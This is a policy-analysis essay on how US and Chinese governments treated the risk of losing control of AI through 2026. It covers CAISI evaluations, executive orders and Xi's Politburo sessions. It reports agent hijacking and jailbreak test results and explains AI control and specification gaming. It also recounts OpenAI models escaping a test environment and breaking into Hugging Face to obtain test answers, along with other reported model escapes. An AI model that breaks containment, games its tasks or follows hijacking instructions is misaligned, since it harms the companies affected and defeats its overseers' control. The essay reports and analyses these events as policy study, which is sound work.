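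The programme would cover interpretability, control and robustness, which means a model's ability to withstand attacks and attempts to trick it. The plan does not define "AI control systems". AI safety researchers use "AI control" to mean methods that keep a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to, such as having a second, trusted model check its actions. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper that House Science Committee staff wrote for a hearing, explains the term in a roughly similar way, as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control".

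That interpretation comes from Congress, but the White House gave a different reason for the research. It said unpredictable models are hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake", and that better research would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the trade publication Breaking Defense summarised the passage the same way. An officer who can't predict what a targeting system will do has a reliability problem. It could become a loss of control if the system also resisted correction, but the passage doesn't mention resistance, deception or escape.

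The same passage recommends a "hackathon" in which American academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws. "Use control" is a term from nuclear weapons engineering for preventing unauthorised people from setting off a warhead. If the drafters had that meaning in mind, "control" here refers to preventing misuse rather than loss of control.

The second passage deals with testing frontier models. According to the Action Plan, the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Its examples are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities, but again not autonomy. CAISI is to lead the tests in partnership with the companies. The Action Plan justifies testing even American models on the grounds that they offer a preview of what foreign adversaries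 will soon have. That argument works for weapons knowledge but makes less sense for a model that might escape its own developers, because such a model would be a danger in the United States before any adversary had a copy.

The third passage calls for emergency planning so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, are to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including the "fly-away kits" they take to emergencies. The government's cybersecurity agency is to add AI to its response manuals.

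These measures would help if an AI system locked administrators out of a hospital network, whatever the cause. But a team prepared for a system failure expects the system to stop working. The plan does not cover the other preparations needed for a system that keeps working and resists removal, such as ways to cut off its computing power and find any copies.

None of the plan's three parts names AI escaping human control as a danger. The plan recommends research that bears on the danger, but justifies it on other grounds and specifies no funding for it. Some of its other recommendations would make it harder to keep control of AI. The plan seeks to encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and no developer can recall. It also calls for the Pentagon to move each successfully automated task to AI permanently and "as quickly as practicable". The military benefits may justify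 this, but fewer people would stay practiced at doing the work without AI.

### What CAISI tested

CAISI's first big publication under its new name evaluated a Chinese developer's models, as the plan had instructed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared on September 30, 2025, and Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

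Two of the tests are closely related to control. In the agent hijacking test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in the simulation. In the jailbreaking test, which used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

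Hijacking an agent and jailbreaking a model are both misuse, because a person is directing the system in each case, even though a hijacked agent has left its user's control. Both tests measure how easily the wrong people can get a model to comply, so a model could pass them perfectly and still deceive everyone.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method shows what kind of question CAISI was asking. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

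pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated the abilities from the results and converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving any given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The comparison uses nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

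None of the nine tests in CAISI's comparison measures whether a model obeys its operators. The international report lists the ability to undermine control as one condition for loss of control, and skill at hacking and programming is part of that ability. But the comparison doesn't show whether a model tends to use it, and a more capable model scores better whatever it would do with its skills.

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. It reported mainly on the model's general and cyber capabilities, its weak safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and sensitive biology, and its comparatively good resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks. These evaluations followed the tasks that Lutnick and the Action Plan had set, which did not include autonomy. They are only the published part of CAISI's work. The centre tests American models under voluntary agreements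 and may have kept some results private.

### A request about misaligned agents

A less prominent document from January 2026 deals with loss of control more directly than the Action Plan. In it, CAISI asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. NIST lists three kinds of risk in the request: an agent may read hostile data, as in hijacking; someone may have corrupted the model during training; or the model may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", for instance through specification gaming or by pursuing "misaligned objectives".

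Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Misaligned objectives are goals that differ from those of the people in charge. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes a second passage, in which CAISI asks about the risk that "uncompromised models" may still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of computer systems. "Uncompromised" here means that nobody has tampered with the model or is attacking it.

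This text does well on the first two of the five questions because it names a cause and separates AI that acts against its users from AI that outsiders have turned against them. The official version, NIST (2026), also mentions defences that would work in either case. One is "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Another is building the system so that a trusted model has a role in what the agent does.

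The request scores poorly on the other three questions. A request for information is among the weakest documents an agency can issue, because it invites comments and obliges nobody to act. CAISI also framed the problem as computer security, so the harms in view are stolen data and broken systems rather than human extinction. CAISI staff members Riggs, Hamin and colleagues later analysed the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, but that summary imposes no requirements.

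### Whether anyone paid for the control research

Six months after the Action Plan, the House Science Committee called Kratsios to testify about the plan's progress. The committee's briefing paper lists several recommendations that had already led to spending. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. It had also committed $75 million to open AI models for science, with another $77 million coming from the chipmaker Nvidia.

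The paper repeats the recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness but reports no programme, budget or start date for it. The plan also included a recommendation to prioritise these fields in a new national strategy for AI research. The only step towards that strategy mentioned in the paper is an April 2025 request for public comments, made three months before the plan came out.

It remains unclear whether the DARPA programme received its own funding. The committee doesn't oversee the Pentagon, so its staff may have missed a DARPA project, and DARPA could have paid for the work out of existing programmes. On the day the White House published the plan, it also released three executive orders, on "woke" AI in government, AI exports and permits for data centres. None covered control research, though an order would have been an easy way to show that the research was urgent.

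### Dropping the subject or dropping the word

Commentators disagreed about what renaming the institute meant. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described it as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name".

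Carvao is right about the political leadership. Trump's January order, Vance's speech and Lutnick's statement do not treat loss of control as a danger, and Lutnick's list omits the test subject closest to it. But Carvao gives the old institute too much credit, because its main guidance covered only misuse. In January 2026, CAISI asked about the case that this guidance left out.

The Action Plan directed NIST to remove three subjects from the government's general framework for AI risk: misinformation, diversity and climate change. The list did not include loss of control or speculative risks in general, and another chapter recommended research on AI control. The administration's hostility to "safety" seems to have been aimed mainly at content rules and regulation, and work on misbehaving models could continue if officials called it security or reliability.

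MacKenzie's reading is therefore closer to what happened at CAISI if "core mission" means testing for cyber and weapons risks, but it is too generous about loss of control. The technical staff continued some of the work, and NIST still described agent hijacking, which the staff had written about a year earlier, as a key area of focus. But no senior official asked CAISI in 2025 to find out whether a model would escape its operators' control, though the White House returned to testing frontier models in a 2026 order.

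## Washington in 2026: voluntary model testing, rogue agents and "super intelligence"

In 2026 the Trump administration returned to testing frontier models, mainly because of the threat they posed to computer security. Anthropic had revealed that its model Mythos could discover and exploit previously unknown software flaws. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* calls this a watershed moment (Coleman, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the effect on the financial sector, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on May 5 that CAISI had reached voluntary agreements with several leading developers to see their models before release.

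### The order that Trump called off

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he said the United States was leading China in AI and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

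Trump had also heard from opponents of the order. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role, as did David Sacks, who had left his White House job earlier in the year for an outside advisory council.

The draft they stopped was already mild. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe it as so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences between the draft and the order Trump later signed. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, while the signed order allows 30. Some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials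 who must be consulted.

Some officials wanted to make testing compulsory instead. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the shorter period and the voluntary approach over their opposition. The reported dispute was about how long companies would wait and whether they would have a choice, and neither side seems to have argued about whether a model might escape its developer's control.

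### What the June order covers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 without a ceremony. Its full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention loss of control, deception, resistance to shutdown or self-copying.

The order names cyberattack as the danger. Trump wrote that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", and made it US policy to harden government and private computer systems against "external threats" and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. In a separate section, he tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Throughout the order, the attacker is a criminal or a foreign adversary. The order doesn't mention even biological and chemical weapons, which were on CAISI's list a year earlier.

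Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help select those partners.

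| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers used to define the models | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| How a model comes under the order | Published computing threshold | Classified test of cyber skills |
| Who tests the model | The developer, which reports any results | The government, if the developer gives access |
| What companies must do | Report training plans, security and test results | Nothing |
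| Power to delay a release | None | None |

The newer design is better in one respect, because the NSA can measure what a model does, whereas computing power is a crude proxy for danger. A good test of hacking skill would also identify models that are able to break out of a laboratory's systems, though it would not show whether they were likely to try.

The administration played down how much it was doing. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House wrote on social media (Fortune, 2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

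Moving the work to the NSA also made it harder for outsiders to follow. CAISI belongs to a civilian agency and had published several of its evaluations. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports were right, CAISI could find that a model had deceived its testers without the public learning of it.

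### Two models taken off the market

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two leading American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The June order did not prevent this because the department used export controls, which rest on other legal powers.

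Coleman writes that the trigger was reportedly a warning from Amazon, which had told officials how a user could get around Fable 5's safeguards. By the end of June, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols and make the model's filters block dangerous cyber requests more aggressively. Fable 5 then became available again worldwide. Mythos 5 was restored only to government-approved US organisations, according to Newsday (2026).

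Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Among AI researchers, "alignment" usually means that a model's goals match the intentions of the people in charge of it, and a failure of alignment is one way to lose control. Lutnick seems to have meant something else, since the conditions Coleman lists are about misuse, in which users get dangerous help from the model.

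This was the administration's costliest step against a frontier model in the first half of 2026. It kept an American company's best products from paying customers for more than two weeks, during the race with China that Trump had cited in May. Relations with Anthropic were already strained, so fear of the model may not have been the only motive. But the episode shows that the government could act within days, without a new law, once it decided that a model was dangerous.

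The government also used gentler methods. At its request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. Coleman notes that the models became publicly available on July 9, more than three weeks before the testing framework was ready.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was.

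Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their tendency to refuse such tasks reduced. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Along the way they used four accounts on other companies' services.

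Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. It detected and contained the intrusion, largely with the help of its own AI tools. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials.

No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, which makes the breach different from misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI attributed the breach to the models being "hyperfocused" on solving the test. That is a clear example of specification gaming, the loophole-seeking that CAISI had asked companies about in January.

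Whether it counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The models acted outside human direction, but people stopped them within days and the known damage was modest. On Apollo Research's three-degree scale, it would probably count as a deviation, like the deleted database and the unwanted purchase, but it was much more worrying because the models got through a barrier engineers built to contain them.

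In August, OpenAI attributed the breach to a systemic failure of both alignment and security, and traced the agents' behaviour back to May, as Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported. The test conditions may also have contributed, since OpenAI had told its models to hack, had weakened their safeguards, and was running them in a test environment with a security flaw. A model with its normal safeguards might have stayed inside. Coleman also mentions reports in early August that a frontier model from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped their own test environments.

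### How Washington responded

The first official reactions were brief. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), although Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. On July 23, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026).

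On July 29, a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering controls on AI. "We're looking at controls," Trump said, calling the situation "freewheeling a little bit, so we have to be careful in both ways" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He said being careful also meant not restricting American companies so much that they came second to China, which he claimed "has virtually no controls". That is wrong, since China has binding rules on AI, though they were written largely with political content in mind.

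These sentences are the closest Trump came that summer to treating a runaway model as a problem for the government. He didn't describe the controls, and he said twice in the same answer that he did not want to restrict the companies.

The White House finished the testing framework a few days later but decided not to publish it. The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework built around it. A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4 (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

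Based on what is public, the framework would have done little about the July incident. Coleman reports that officials encouraged companies to share their models as close to public release as possible, and left out models that anyone can download. OpenAI's prototype was an internal research model never meant for release, and it escaped during the kind of cyber test that the order asks the government to run. The order does let developers consult the government about models still under development, and the unpublished text may include rules on containing them. But the 30 days of access end when a model goes to outside partners, so a company can work with a dangerous model in-house for months before the 30 days begin.

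Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke about the policy more fully than any other official, at a security conference in Las Vegas on August 4. He acknowledged "obviously specific security concerns" about AI. He wanted a flexible network in which companies and agencies share information so they can repair the damage quickly after a breach. According to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he said a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be obsolete 48 hours after it was complete.

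Cairncross has a point about speed, since Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 all appeared within about three months and federal rules usually take far longer to write. His objection is weaker against simple duties that don't depend on the latest technology, such as telling the government within a day when a model has escaped. A plan to repair damage quickly also assumes that the damage can be repaired. That was true of Hugging Face, but people who worry about severe loss of control doubt it would be true in such a case.

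None of these officials announced an inquiry into OpenAI or a new requirement to contain models during testing. The formal demands for answers came from Congress, including a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) and an investigation by Republican senator Josh Hawley, which Solender and Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* in September.

The Commerce Department shut foreigners out of two models in June over a way around Fable's safeguards, but when OpenAI's models actually broke into another American company in July, the response was only a briefing and some remarks. Part of the difference has innocent explanations. By the time OpenAI announced the attack, it was over and the company had locked the prototype away. Export controls are also poorly suited to a model that its developer never deliberately released. Still, officials had a new example of AI acting outside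 human direction, and they kept to the plan they had made before it happened.

### Trump at the United Nations

Trump set out his public position on September 22 in a speech to the UN General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had opened the day by calling for more oversight of AI, drawing on a new brief from a UN scientific panel. The brief's title includes the phrase "the risk of losing human control", and the panel used the Hugging Face break-in as evidence on that risk. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the brief describes a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm.

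Less than an hour later, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He acknowledged that every major technology "brings challenges". He said the people now warning of death by AI and claiming "that robots are going to attack us" were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years.

Trump's rejection of international control in the speech is weak evidence of his view on loss of control, because a government could fear runaway AI and still want to deal with it alone. In the passage about robots, however, he described a cartoonish version of loss of control and dismissed it, whereas his 2025 orders and the June order had left the subject out.

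His argument for dismissing it was poor. A false alarm about the climate would not show that an alarm about AI was false, and according to Borenstein, the 2018 UN report behind the "12 years" line was about the world passing 1.5 degrees of warming. The people asking for oversight that week also included the heads of two AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who were on their way to the UN to make the case, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. They may have had commercial reasons, but they were not the climate campaigners Trump had in mind.

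In the same speech, Trump announced that AI was now officially called "super intelligence". US documents will use the new name, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). The leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial intelligence".

The new name can mislead readers of American documents. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for an AI far better than people at almost everything, which does not clearly exist yet, and many of the gravest warnings about loss of control are about such a system. Trump uses the term for AI of every kind, so a federal notice about "super intelligence" in tax offices might concern an ordinary chatbot. The term's use in an official text after September 2026 is therefore not evidence that the author expects machines to surpass human beings, or worries about what would happen if they did. A warning about superintelligence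 in the older sense also now sounds, in Washington, like a warning about AI in general. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump used the new name when dismissing AI safety advocates.

Trump also posted that month that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he described the Justice Department as the guardrail. That description fits the June order, which relies on prosecutors to punish people who hack with AI, but it fits the Hugging Face case badly. The main federal hacking law is aimed at people who break into a computer intentionally, and by Hugging Face's own account nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in. Prosecutors can deter criminals from misusing a model, but they can't deter the model itself, and they act only after the harm is done.

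### One position or several

Administration officials disagreed about how to handle powerful models. Bessent worried about the banks. Some officials wanted compulsory testing, while Sacks and his allies wanted as little as possible. Axios reported that Cairncross and Bessent clashed over the response to AI, and that the dispute over Anthropic had made their conflict worse. Trump's position also shifted. He called off an order in May, signed a shorter version in June, was "looking at controls" in July and mocked the idea of dangerous robots in September.

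When Cairncross admitted to security concerns, and when the White House wrote of "new cyber and national security considerations", they were talking about hacking, mostly by people. Officials disagreed over how much to do about misuse. Senior officials either said nothing about AI escaping human direction or, in Trump's case, dismissed it, even after an American company had reported a small example of it. The public statements therefore do not support the conclusion that some of these people privately took loss of control seriously while Trump laughed it off.

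Trump's July answer is the best evidence against this reading, because he was asked about a model that had gone rogue and said that the government had to be careful. The classified tests may also cover more than the order requires. The NSA would have good reason to check whether a model that can break into a network might do so unasked, and it would not tell the public if it had. But the clearest description of the problem from Trump's executive branch was still CAISI's January request for information, which technical staff wrote six months before the break-in.

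## China's top leaders: from the 2018 Politburo session to Xi Jinping's 2026 speech

In October 2018 Xi Jinping told China's most senior officials that AI had to be "controllable". In July 2026 he told an international audience in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control, and that measures to prevent loss of control had to keep up with the technology. A Politburo statement in 2023, a Central Committee decision in 2024 and another Politburo session on AI in 2025 came in between. The wording became more specific over those years, but most of each text is about other things, mainly economic development, and none of the five explains how people might lose control of AI.

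### The 2018 session

The Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Party officials, holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to a translator's note in CSET's version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An expert, usually an academic, gives a lecture, and Xi then speaks on the subject. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk writes that Party staff choose the lecturer and may hold three dress rehearsals. One professor spent more than three months preparing. The sessions therefore mostly broadcast a view the leader already holds. Ministries sometimes act on them. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

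The Politburo held its first session on AI on October 31, 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen of Peking University. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the official account in English. Xi spoke mainly about basic research, keeping core technologies under China's control, upgrading industry, and using AI in hospitals, schools and city government. Two sentences near the end cover risk and ethics, right after a passage on AI in policing and public services. Xi wanted officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to ensure that AI was 安全、可靠、可控, or "secure, reliable, and controllable".

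"Controllable" does not specify who controls AI or what would count as failure. Xi tied the term to "the interests of the people and national security", which could cover almost any harm. Both a model that resists its operators and one that leaks state secrets would violate the formula.

### General AI in 2023 and a supervision system in 2024

The Politburo returned to the subject at a regular meeting on the economy in late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The published summary contains one sentence on AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. It means that officials should pay attention to developing general AI, create good conditions for innovation, and pay attention to preventing risks.

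The new term, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or simply "general-purpose AI". *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* (Jiang and Feng) translates it as AGI and reports that it had never appeared in a Politburo statement before. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (Heide) cites the state-run Economic Daily, which defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". If the Politburo meant the term this way, it was encouraging companies to build more autonomous AI while also asking for caution.

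The Politburo didn't specify the risks, so the best clue is what officials did around that time. Earlier in April, the internet regulator, the CAC, had drafted rules requiring a security assessment before a company released a generative AI product to the public. According to Jiang and Feng, the purpose was to keep out content on subversion, violence and pornography.

Beijing's city government followed up on the Politburo statement within weeks, mostly with plans for more computing power and training data. It also wanted security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning those that can sway public opinion. Heide also noticed an interest in "intent alignment", research on making AI do what people intend, which bears directly on loss of control. A city plan ranks far below a Politburo statement, but it shows that some officials were already thinking about more than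 censorship.

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which the Party has traditionally used to launch economic reforms. The resulting decision includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or "establish a system for supervising AI safety". The official English version, in the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), refers to "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

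The Third Plenum decision is the highest-ranking of the five texts because the whole Central Committee approved it. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, describes it as an abstract list of 300 reforms to complete by 2029, without specific targets. Bit Wise counts four references to AI in about 50 pages. One treats AI as a growth industry, another concerns international cooperation, and a third, on generative AI, is in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion.

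The safety clause appears in item 51 of 60, alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Since the Party dealt with online content separately, 安全 here probably means more than politically acceptable answers. Its placement suggests a hazard that inspectors can manage, like contaminated food, rather than a threat to humanity.

Bit Wise reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. About nine months later, the ChinaTalk contributor complained that the clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". Both judgements are reasonable, because the Party had made the commitment at a very high level and had given itself five years to keep it.

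### The April 2025 session

Chinese leaders had started to speak more sharply about AI by early 2025. In January, one of the country's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Around the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that impressed the industry, and Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

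Xi chaired the second study session on AI on April 25. Its official theme was the development and supervision (监管) of AI, whereas the 2018 theme had been the state of the technology and its trends. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture.

CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* gives the readout in Chinese and English. One of the readout's eight paragraphs is about risk, and in it Xi said AI brings opportunities as well as 前所未遇风险挑战, "risks and challenges never encountered before". He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules on use and ethical standards, and to build a 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系, a system for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The stated aim was the same as in 2018, AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

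Xi had described for the first time what a safety system should do. Each of the three functions would help against loss of control. Monitoring could catch a model that is hiding its behaviour, a warning could reach other laboratories that run the same model, and an emergency team could cut off the computers it runs on. But the three functions would also help against a data leak or a wave of fake videos, and Xi gave no example of what he had in mind.

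The other paragraphs recording Xi's remarks cover chips, software, data, industry, education, finance and help for developing countries. The headline is about self-reliance and practical applications. The Chinese readout uses "controllable" (可控) twice, in different senses. The first use is in the self-reliance slogan 自主可控, which Xi applied to software and hardware. Only the second, in the paragraph on risk, concerns how AI behaves.

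### How specialists read the session

DigiChina's *Forum* gathered reactions from China specialists within about a week. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected new regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, pointed out that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks unprecedented. They also found it unusual for such a high-level document to devote a whole paragraph to safety rather than the usual sentence or two.

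But Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. Xi mentioned no specific technology or scenario. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the most extreme risks.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018 despite the advances in AI. The readout does not mention large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence, and Zheng's field was not among the booming ones. Toner noted that Chinese regulators were clearly aware of the newer systems and suggested that the leadership preferred not to make them central, at least in public. Her observation seriously weakens the reading of the session as a response to runaway AI, because warnings about that risk mostly concern the systems Xi left out.

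The ChinaTalk contributor put more weight on the choice of lecturers. Gao Wen had co-written a 2021 paper on countermeasures for the security risks of AGI, and Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword. The contributor therefore compared them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe. The comparison fits Gao better than Zheng, who is quoted warning that technology in general has sometimes led to disaster.

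The same writer thought Xi's phrase "risk warning" echoed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. One of its goals was to set "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". If Xi's phrase came from the association, he may well have had loss of control in mind. But it may have a much more ordinary origin in Chinese emergency planning.

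### AI in the national emergency plan

Chinese officials use the words "monitoring", "warning" and "response" for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. In February 2025, two months before the session, the Central Committee and the State Council published a revised national emergency response plan, which the Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. Under the plan, local authorities and ministries must monitor a long list of hazards, including the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, unusual movements in financial markets and AI safety (人工智能安全).

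*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper on extending China's emergency system to AI, emphasizes this plan and states that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters". This overstates what the plan does. It defines four types of emergency (natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order) and gives examples of each, none of which is an AI incident. The plan mentions AI only in its monitoring list.

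Officials could still use the plan if a model escaped, because its open-ended list of example accidents includes cybersecurity and data security incidents. The Party's cyberspace office, which shares its staff with the CAC, would coordinate the response to a cybersecurity incident. The organisation responsible would have to act at once to contain the problem and report it truthfully. Officials would also have to raise the response level decisively for extreme low-probability, high-risk events.

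That last rule suits a severe loss of control very well, but it covers emergencies of every kind. The plan sets no warning threshold for AI and gives it no lead agency of its own. Officials therefore have a real duty from the highest authorities to keep watch, but the plan does not specify what they should watch for.

Some of the people who wanted an emergency system for AI were concerned about catastrophe. In September 2024 the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined foreign experts in urging governments to prepare for AI emergencies. So did the policy scholar Xue Lan, who had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the standards committee TC260 released a draft guide on emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. This sequence makes it plausible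 that the scientists influenced Xi's wording, but doesn't prove it.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a technical standard, apparently the same guide, with four levels of severity that match those in the national plan. The standard's examples are emergencies more familiar than loss of control. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security belongs to the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs to the next one down. Under the standard, companies should form response teams, run drills and keep their tests up to date. A company that did all this would probably cope better with a model that escaped its control, even though the examples are about content and data.

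### From Xi's phrase to the five-year plan

The State Council's "AI+" policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is more precise about spreading AI than about containing it. Issued in August 2025, it sets targets for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The policy also calls for AI to be safe and controllable, but local officials will find it easier to show progress on adoption. Meeting these targets would increase the number of agents that people need to keep under control.

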